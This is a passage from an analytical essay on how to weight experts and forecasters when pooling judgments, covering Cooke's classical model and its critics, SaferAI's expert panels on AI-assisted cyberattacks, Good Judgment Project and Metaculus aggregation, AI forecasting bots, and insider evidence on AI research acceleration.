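Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the same 33 studies. They used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score the pools. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which a study with ten questions has 45. The performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than the equal-weight pool in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be about 0.1%.

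The performance-weighted pool's advantage was much smaller on held-out questions. Its combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weight pool's on the questions that set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the held-out ones. All of the remaining advantage came from narrower distributions, since its information score was about double the equal-weight pool's but its calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Organisers who mainly worry about surprises could reasonably prefer the equal-weight pool.

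*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on held-out questions in 42 of the 49 studies. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.50, so neither pool looks badly calibrated. However, the researchers often scored only two or three held-out questions at a time, too few to detect anything but severe miscalibration.

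The pools' middle estimates were also typically closer to the truth than the plain average of the experts' middle values, which is what organisers get if they ask only for best guesses. That average's errors were typically 65% larger than the performance-weighted pool's and 46% larger than the equal-weight pool's, so the equal-weight pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the whole distributions, which organisers can do without any test questions.

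In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but the middle estimates of both pools were close to 200.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck, much as Dalkey had with his students. They shuffled each panel's answers randomly among its members 1,000 times and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score would rank in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. These experts therefore differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty, and more clearly than Dalkey's students had differed in accuracy. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth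 of the panels, where performance weights would help little.

This may be why performance weights do better here than in the studies behind the forecast combination puzzle. When most of a panel's members are badly calibrated and a few are good, the best weights are unlikely to be nearly equal. The advantage was also larger in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5. In those studies, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was typically 2.1 times the equal-weight pool's, compared with 1.2 times in the rest.

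### Critics and replies

Cooke co-wrote both of these analyses of his own method, and some earlier checks by other researchers were less favourable. In 2008 Robert Clemen, who wrote the 1989 review of combined forecasts, tested whether the method worked on questions that had not been used to set the weights. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the pool on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about one time in five.

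Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to more studies and found that the performance-weighted pool did worse on removed questions than on the questions that set its weights. It still significantly outperformed equal weights across 28 studies in 2008, but they found no significant difference across 40 studies in 2009.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and two experts put the probability of heads at 80% and 20%. If they are weighted by how well they fit all the tosses, each gets half the weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens in reverse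 when a head is removed, so each removal shifts weight towards the expert who did worse on the removed question.

The bias is real, but the example also supports Clemen's concern. A single toss moves the first expert's weight from 50% to 80%, which is a large change for one piece of evidence.

Colson and Cooke also question Lin and Cheng's calculations, which differ considerably from published results for the same studies. They put more trust in an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, whose code they checked against the method's standard software, correcting a few errors. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the test questions in 62 studies, and performance weights won in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke combined these studies with their own, removed overlaps, and averaged over splits of every size. Performance weights won in 54 of the resulting 73 studies.

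That is good evidence that the method helps on average, but weaker evidence that it helps any particular panel. In the San Diego study, the performance-weighted pool won on the questions used to set its weights but lost on held-out questions, no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights. The weights can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 20 ice-sheet experts who answered 16 test questions. Eight of the experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

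Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tried adding performance weights to the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In this protocol, each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates, then makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates, typically with equal weights. To reduce overconfidence, they often ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order, and then for their confidence that the truth lies within the range.

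Hemming and colleagues used the answers that 58 experts, in eight groups, gave to 13 questions about future monitoring of the Great Barrier Reef. They adjusted each range to 90% confidence to treat the answers as percentiles. The equal-weight pool had a median calibration score of 0.36 across the groups, and none of the four versions of performance weighting did better. The two versions with an optimised cut-off gave narrower distributions, which raised the median combined score from 0.41 to 0.50 and 0.60. But in some groups the optimised pools' best estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual. The study used the same 13 questions to set the weights and score the pools, so the true benefit was probably smaller.

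The researchers conclude that performance weights can help, but that there is no guarantee in advance that they will, and that decision-makers have to judge whether the benefit is worth the time and expense. Although scientists monitor the reef closely, the researchers had trouble finding questions that would be answered within three to six months.

Cooke and colleagues reply to the objection about cost that most of the work goes into writing clear target questions, which organisers should do anyway and which often suggests suitable test questions. They consider it harder to find analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it to experts and clients. They also advise against sending a questionnaire to a large group of experts and hoping for replies. The mass surveys of AI researchers are closer to that approach than to a supervised panel, so adding ten test questions to one would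 not reproduce the conditions in which the classical model has worked.

### SaferAI's panels on cyberattacks

Small supervised panels on AI risk do exist. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing risks from AI, used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI models would help a criminal group create malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

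The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest their AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it in their group and two and a half to revise it.

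SaferAI invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question, then averaged the remaining estimates with equal weights.

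Leaving out those two was probably right, but it meant setting weights after seeing the answers. Test questions in the same format might have exposed the misunderstanding earlier.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's later, fuller method in six steps. The method breaks an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. Experts estimate how these change as AI models become more capable, again using the IDEA protocol, and a computer simulation combines the estimates into a total. SaferAI also uses panels of language models as simulated experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant field.

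None of the six steps is to score the experts on questions with known answers. Murray and colleagues did run a small check on one cybersecurity expert who was reviewing their estimates of the risk without AI. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention and could spot a bad estimate, but it does not measure how well calibrated his own estimates would be. SaferAI validates the simulated experts by comparing them with human ones, which shows whether the two groups agree but not whether either is right. The classical model could score both groups, since Cooke allows an "expert" to be a piece of computer code.

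It is unclear whether any other elicitation on AI has used scored test questions. Cooke's list of 58 studies from 2006 to 2021 includes panels on ice sheets, oil, political violence and invasive carp. No study is labeled as being about AI, but some labels are too cryptic to identify the subject, and the list ends before most of the large AI forecasting projects began.

Only about 27% of the experts whom Colson and Cooke reviewed had calibration scores above 0.05. If the seven experts in SaferAI's pilot were similar, performance weighting with a cut-off at that level would have given weight to only about two of them. That might have improved the estimate, but the estimate would have depended heavily on two people's views about malware. Ten test questions, at seven and a half minutes each, would also have added 75 minutes to a two-hour workshop.

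### What good AI test questions would look like

The classical model works with quantities, but panels on AI risk usually ask for probabilities. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities in 1991, but Hanea and Nane report that few people have used it and that it needs many more test questions. They also advise against mixing the two kinds of question. A good record on quantities may therefore be a poor basis for weighting a forecaster's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

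Some AI forecasts fit the method. For example, half of AI Impacts' respondents gave the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and an analyst can treat those years as percentiles. For a question like SaferAI's, organisers could ask about a frequency, such as the share of participants in a trial who complete a malware exercise. The trial would produce a number to compare with the experts' ranges, whereas nobody observes the true probability of a single attack succeeding.

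Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how close they are to the target subject and by whether the answer exists yet. For a panel on AI and malware, the four combinations might look like this:

| Subject | Answer does not exist yet | Answer exists, but the experts have not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | Share of participants who will complete a malware exercise with a new model's help in next month's trial (best) | The same share in a finished but unpublished trial (reasonable) |
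| Related to the target | Number of Cybench tasks that a company's next model will solve (reasonable) | An existing model's score on a private programming benchmark (last resort) |

General-knowledge questions, such as the year a company released a model, would be a bad choice. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, and that experts' answers to them do not predict how well they do in their own field. Hanea and Nane recommend a balance of questions when a subject combines several disciplines, so a panel on AI and malware would need some about criminals and some about AI models. Questions about very rare events are also unsuitable. Hemming and colleagues had difficulty with counts that were often zero, and the monthly number of AI-run attacks on power stations might present the same problem.

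Even good AI test questions do not last long. Once a result is public, experts can look it up, so the organisers need a new question. Benchmarks also stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, because every expert can then predict the next score. Murray and colleagues exclude such benchmarks from their risk models because the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. They add that when a trial measures how much a model helps people, the results apply only to that model, so they quickly become obsolete.

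The answer to a test question can change quickly, as results on Cybench show. In the original evaluation, without guidance, the AI models solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In a later evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken humans up to 32 minutes. Murray and colleagues cite both results. Some models, including GPT-4o, took part in both evaluations, so new models cannot explain the whole change. The institute used its own software to help the models work through the tasks. A test question about a model's score therefore has to specify the software and the number of attempts as well as the model, or two experts could give different answers and both be right.

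Questions about the future avoid the risk that experts look up the answers, but organisers have to wait for the results. If they wait three to six months, as the reef researchers planned to, they would then know which experts to trust. But new AI models may have come out by then, so the organisers might have to ask those experts the target questions again.

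## The case for weighting by forecasting record

Organisers don't need to write test questions if their forecasters already have a forecasting record. Tournaments and forecasting websites score people on hundreds of questions about elections, prices and wars, and organisers can use those scores to weight the same people's forecasts about AI. Such a record measures general forecasting skill, not knowledge of AI. But it can be much longer than a ten-question test, and it usually consists of probabilities, which panels on AI risk also ask for.

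### How the Good Judgment Project weighted people

The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. An early paper, *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012), compared four ways of organising more than 2,000 forecasters. Teams and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, did better than averages of individual forecasts.

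*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project combined its teams' forecasts in the last season. The algorithm discarded old forecasts, keeping roughly the latest 20% on each question for ordinary forecasters, and then took a weighted average of those it kept. A person's weight depended mainly on their past Brier scores, but it also rose with how often they updated their forecasts, how long they spent on the site, and how well they did on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Updating counted because, as Atanasov explained in Scientific American, accurate forecasters change their forecasts often and in small steps.

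Finally, the algorithm extremized the average p, which means moving it away from 50% because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence:

P = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

For ordinary forecasters a was 1.5, which turns an average of 80% into 89% and the five-forecaster panel's 19.4% into 10.6%.

The most accurate ordinary forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one. That is a small share of the total weight in a crowd of hundreds, but on the panel of five it would be 80% if the other four had equal weights. The linear pool would then be 50% if the forecaster who said 60% had the best record, and 6% if the forecaster who said 2% did. Organisers of small expert panels would therefore need much more even weights.

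The researchers set all these values using the first three seasons and tested them on the 136 questions of the fourth:

| Team forecasters | Brier score, plain average | Brier score, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 430 ordinary forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| 139 superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 |

These scores are on the doubled scale, from 0 to 2. The full algorithm improved on the plain average by 11% for ordinary forecasters and 6% for superforecasters. More than half of the ordinary forecasters were new that season and started without a record, so the weights may have had less effect than they would in an established crowd.

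Weighting explains only part of the improvement, because the algorithm also discarded old forecasts and extremized. Extremizing alone may explain much of it. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices from a prediction market of superforecasters, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, a larger gain than the full algorithm produced for superforecasters in teams.

An earlier paper on the same tournament, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), found that market prices beat the simple mean of people's forecasts in both seasons it covered. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result, again making all three changes together.

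*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. The project's best algorithm did outperform the analysts, but partly because the two groups' forecasts were combined differently.

Still, forecasters' records reflected real differences in skill that the weights could capture. Among ordinary forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, rank in one season correlated at 0.38 with rank in the next. The correlation was only 0.20 in the prediction markets, where one lucky bet can give a trader a high rank for the season.

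A theoretical result also supports learning weights from a record. Neyman and Roughgarden give an algorithm for the logarithmic pool that starts with equal weights and adjusts them after each question resolves. Its loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over T questions, the expected gap between its total loss and that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight grows no faster than √T × log T, so the gap per question shrinks towards zero. It may shrink slowly, since going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the upper bound per question by a factor of only five.

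The guarantee requires forecasters who are at least roughly calibrated. If one forecaster gives almost no chance to an event that then happens, a logarithmic pool that includes them can incur a loss too large for better weights to make up later. Even rough calibration is a demanding condition, since many of the experts in Colson and Cooke's studies were badly calibrated.

### Weighting people by what they add

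A person can have a good Brier score without improving the pooled forecast. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, therefore propose measuring each person's contribution to the pool. This is how much worse the pool's score gets, on average over many resolved questions, when that person's forecasts are removed. Only people with positive contributions receive any weight.

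Suppose the event in the five-forecaster example happens. The linear pool of 19.4% has a Brier score of 0.650. Without the 60% forecaster, the pool falls to 9.25% and its score worsens to 0.824. Without the 2% forecaster, it rises to 23.75% and its score improves to 0.581. The table gives the contributions of all five people on this one question:

| Forecast | Contribution if the event happens | Contribution if it does not |
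|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.174 | −0.029 |
| 20% | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| 10% | −0.037 | +0.010 |
| 5% | −0.057 | +0.015 |
| 2% | −0.068 | +0.019 |

The 20% forecaster contributes almost nothing either way, because 20% is close to the pool. Someone who always repeated the panel's average would contribute zero, since removing them would leave the average unchanged. Yet they would have the same Brier score as the pool, which is always at least as good as the members' average score. Weights based on individual accuracy would therefore favour this person, whereas contribution weights favour someone who disagrees with the panel and turns out to be right.

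They can also give credit to a dissenter who is often wrong. On questions like this one, the 60% forecaster's average contribution is positive if more than about one in seven of the events happen. This could suit forecasts about AI, where a few people may know something the majority has missed.

However, weighting by contribution can make the pool less accurate. Suppose the five people give these same forecasts on many questions, and 20% of the events happen. The 60% forecaster is the least accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.32, while the others score between 0.16 and 0.19. But the equal-weight pool is 19.4%, very close to the actual frequency, because the one high forecast offsets the low ones. The 60% forecaster therefore has by far the largest contribution, and weights proportional to contribution would give that person 82% of the total. The pool would rise to about 50%, and its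 average Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.25.

This is an extreme case, because real forecasters do not repeat the same numbers. The problem is that a contribution measures the effect of removing a person from an equal-weight pool, which may be very different from the effect of giving them more weight. In practice the two approaches may often favour the same people. Atanasov and colleagues cite Budescu and Chen's work as evidence that top performers also tend to make positive contributions.

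### Small crowds of the best forecasters

A simpler way to use a record is to pick the best forecasters, count them equally and ignore everyone else. In 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick compared such select crowds with whole crowds in 90 data sets. The select crowds did slightly better.

In the Good Judgment Project the difference was larger, and selecting good forecasters improved the pool more than the choice of algorithm did. The project invited the top 2% of each season's forecasters to become superforecasters. In the final season, a plain average of 139 superforecasters scored 0.166, while the full algorithm scored 0.203 with 430 ordinary forecasters (lower is better). Two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, averaged 0.176.

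The two crowds' pooled forecasts were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters did better because they were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as Ben was compared with Ann in the earlier example. Organisers who select forecasters by calibration alone might therefore miss much of what made the superforecasters valuable.

But the crowds differed in more than selection. The project put superforecasters in teams with each other and invited them to workshops, and the title may have made them try harder. Picking the best 20 respondents from a survey of AI researchers would not reproduce any of these conditions.

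Metaculus data provide evidence against relying on small groups of top forecasters. An employee took 1,033 binary questions, each with at least 50 forecasters, and pooled the forecasts of the 5 to 30 users with the best reputation scores when each question opened. Like Metaculus's usual crowd forecast, the pool was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight. The best users almost always did worse on average than the whole crowd. The top five did worse even than the rest of the crowd. Groups of 20 or more reliably beat the rest of the crowd on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but did worse than the rest on more popular questions.

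Stale forecasts may explain part of this. The comparison covered the whole time each question was open, and a forecast counted until its author replaced it. In a crowd of 200, somebody has usually reacted to the latest news, while ten excellent forecasters may not have looked at the question for a month. The ten might have scored better if everyone had answered on the same afternoon. Most surveys about AI collect their answers within a few weeks, so staleness should matter less there than on Metaculus.

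The reputation score is also an imperfect measure of skill. New users start slightly below zero, so a low score may only mean that a user is new. Users who forecast late on a question also tend to earn fewer points, however accurate they are. Removing the users with the worst reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate.

Metaculus also had an algorithm that gave every forecaster some weight, with more for those with good records, and then extremized the result. It mostly outperformed both the whole crowd and the selected users. Together with the Good Judgment Project's results, this suggests that when a crowd is large, organisers should give weaker forecasters less weight instead of excluding them. But because both projects also extremized their forecasts, it is hard to tell how much the weighting contributed.

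### Metaculus's test with AI forecasters

Selection has worked much better with AI forecasters. Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments in which developers enter bots, programs that use language models to research questions and give probabilities. A team of the ten best bots then competes with ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site.

Wilson's analysis of the spring 2026 round, *FutureEval Spring Results*, explains how Metaculus picks the bots. The professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked the bots by their total scores on the other 198, then compared a team of the top ten with the team of professionals on the 99. A bot therefore could not qualify through luck on the questions that decided the match. Within each team every member counted equally, and on yes-or-no questions the team's forecast was the median of its members'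 forecasts.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best bots averaged a match score of −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots averaged −12.08. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, those scores would correspond to bot probabilities of 59.8% and 53%. The professionals' lead over the ten best bots was far too small to rule out luck (p = 0.935).

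Adding more bots made the pool worse because many of them were weak or nearly identical. In the spring round, 65 of the bots belonged to Metaculus and used the same prompt with different models or search tools. Eleven of these ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1. In an equal-weight pool, each near-copy counts as another independent opinion, so adding near-copies shifts the pool, much as doubling the number of risk researchers or engineers did in the earlier example.

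Picking a single winner would have been worse than picking a group. The top bot in the spring scored −4.51 by itself, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. About 200 questions were enough to find a good group of bots but not to rank its members, because the scores of the top ten were too close to tell which was really the best.

It is unclear how far this applies to human experts. A tournament that anyone can enter with any model probably has a wider range of skill than a panel of specialists, so selecting the best entrants probably improves its forecasts more.

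### AI forecasters as panel members

An AI forecaster can build up a long record quickly because it can answer as many questions as people can write. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, introduces a benchmark of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, far more than a busy human expert would probably answer. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard that runs the major AI models on most of the site's open questions.

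A bot's forecasting record may become outdated, though. Metaculus lets developers change their bots during a season, so a score from January may belong to a version no longer in use by April. The new version might be better, but organisers would have to score it to find out.

AI forecasters may also make the same mistakes as one another, which is a bigger problem. Of the developers who replied to Metaculus's survey after the spring round, the ten highest-placed had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in producing their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Models with similar training may share blind spots, and forecasters built on the same model are likely to share even more.

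If ten bots have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only 18%, compared with 90% for independent errors. Averaging all 274 bots would reduce it by only 20%, because averaging can't remove the error they share.

If a panel gave equal weight to ten such bots and ten human experts, half of the weight would go to what is almost a single opinion. Contribution weights would not reliably solve this, because removing one of ten near-identical bots hardly changes the pool. Each bot would seem to add nothing, even if the ten together were the most useful part of the panel. Organisers could instead pool the bots first and then decide how much weight to give the pooled forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) avoids the problem by showing forecasts from three AI companies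 beside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd.

AI forecasters can also copy the crowd. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that had demonstrably beaten the market price it was given. A forecaster that repeats the market price can have an excellent record and still add nothing to a panel whose members have already seen that price.

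### How AI forecasters compare with superforecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions. Earlier that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with an uncertainty range extending to November 2027.

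In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On questions that the benchmark generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

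The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the newest models have answered entirely different ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi but between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, so a modest lead for the superforecasters remains quite possible.

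Good Judgment objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from databases. It argues that its clients ask about novel situations with little data. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection matters for panels on advanced AI, whose questions are closer to the ones its clients ask.

Live competitions show similar results, without the adjustment for difficulty. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best humans. In Metaculus's summer test, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

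In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, although both kept underestimating AI progress. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Panels on AI risk often ask such questions. Saeri and colleagues, for example, asked about catastrophe with and without precautions. An AI forecaster with a good record on traditional questions may therefore deserve less weight on such a panel than its record suggests.

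## The case for weighting by knowledge of AI

People who forecast elections and wars well may not forecast AI well. Most adults have followed politics for years and know roughly how governments behave, but few people outside the field know how AI systems work. Political forecasters can also use base rates, which are the frequencies of similar past events. Someone who knows little about a country can still start from how often its governments lose elections, but nobody has a comparable starting point for AI systems that do not exist yet. AI also changes much faster than politics usually does, and people inside AI companies see results that outsiders don't.

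Giving more weight to people who know more about AI can improve a pooled forecast only if organisers can tell who has that knowledge and the knowledge makes those people's probabilities better.

### What people inside AI companies can see

In 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how fast Anthropic was improving its Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

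Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning about how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other AI developers. The main evidence left unredacted was an internal benchmark index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI were also redacted. She works at METR but had not seen the full report.

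The result surprised some of the best-informed outsiders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

Suppose a panel had considered that question in August, and ten outsiders had answered 4% while one insider, who had seen the company's data, had answered 50%. The equal-weight linear pool would have been 8.2% and the logarithmic pool 5.3%, so the insider's knowledge would have had little effect on either. The insider would have needed 46% of the weight to raise the linear pool to 25%.

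Some of the evidence was already public, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by METR's result, although he had no inside access either. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and people at AI companies had been warning about rapid progress for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz thinks the outsiders were wrong largely because they had not believed the insiders.

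But believing Anthropic's public statements would not have been quite enough. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

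Insiders can also misread what they see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Staff surveys are especially problematic. When Anthropic reported that a new model had made employees about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. In an experiment in early 2025, software developers who used AI tools took 19% longer to finish their tasks but thought the tools had saved them time. Developers probably do work faster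 with AI now, but the experiment shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

Later staff reports fit the outside evidence better. Cotra estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the overall pace of progress. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI was not speeding up, so she estimated that research would have to produce improvements two to three times as fast. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but it makes the staff's figure harder to dismiss.

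Organisers who know that a panellist has confidential information may overrate that information. In experiments, people tend to treat secret information as better than public information. An insider may also have a commercial interest in the answer, and may know a lot about one company's research but no more than other forecasters about its competitors.

When information can be shared, giving it to the whole panel makes more sense than giving extra weight to the person who has it. Within five days of METR's report, Lifland and five co-authors all predicted that AI would probably become able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. METR's conclusions were the biggest single reason for the change, even without most of the evidence behind them. Extra weight for insiders is more useful when they can't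 explain their reasons to the other panellists.

### Self-rated expertise

Organisers usually can't tell how much each forecaster knows, so the simplest approach is to ask. RAND researchers did this in many of their Delphi experiments. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) had 151 students in eight groups forecast demographic, economic and political events up to about six months ahead. The students rated their own knowledge of each question before answering it. The researchers later found satisfactory answers to 32 of the 40 questions.

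Groups tended to be more accurate when they rated themselves higher. The correlation between a group's self-rating and its error was −0.60, compared with −0.46 in earlier experiments with almanac questions. This helps in deciding how far to trust a group's answer, but not which members to trust. An easy question could raise everyone's self-rating and reduce everyone's error, even if the people who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the rest.

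In *The Delphi Method, III*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran examined whether self-ratings can also identify the more accurate members of a group. RAND's researchers later listed this kind of selection among several changes that had improved estimates much more than anonymous feedback had. This is the best evidence for self-rating, but it comes from laboratory experiments rather than panels of specialists, who may have more pride invested in their ratings.

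Even honest self-ratings are hard to turn into weights. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) propose a way to estimate an organisation's risk of cyberattack. Security experts estimate how well the organisation's defences work and rate their own expertise on a scale of ordered labels. The method multiplies each expert's contribution by the number attached to their label. Shaffer and Voicu acknowledge that this arithmetic "is not valid" because the labels only rank the experts, but they call it a practical compromise.

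The way organisers number the boxes on a rating scale can greatly change the pooled forecast. Suppose that in the panel of five (2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%) the 60% forecaster ticks the top box of a five-point scale and everyone else ticks the bottom one. If the organisers number the boxes from 1 to 5, the 60% forecaster has five times anyone else's weight and the linear pool is 37%. If they number the boxes from 0 to 4, the other four forecasters have no weight and the pool is 60%. With equal weights it is 19%.

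Shaffer and Voicu limit the harm that self-ratings can do by calculating the mean and median of the pool with and without them, and using the lowest of the four results as their estimate of how well a defence works. The self-ratings can lower this estimate but never raise it. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues avoided having to put numbers on levels of knowledge by asking only whether experts had relevant knowledge of a risk, but this gives someone who barely qualifies the same weight as the leading specialist.

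### Credentials, citations and reputation

Organisers could use signs of expertise that other people can check, such as degrees, publications and standing among colleagues. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested these signs in six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about their field, from 0 (no expertise) to 10 (highly expert). They then answered five to ten questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

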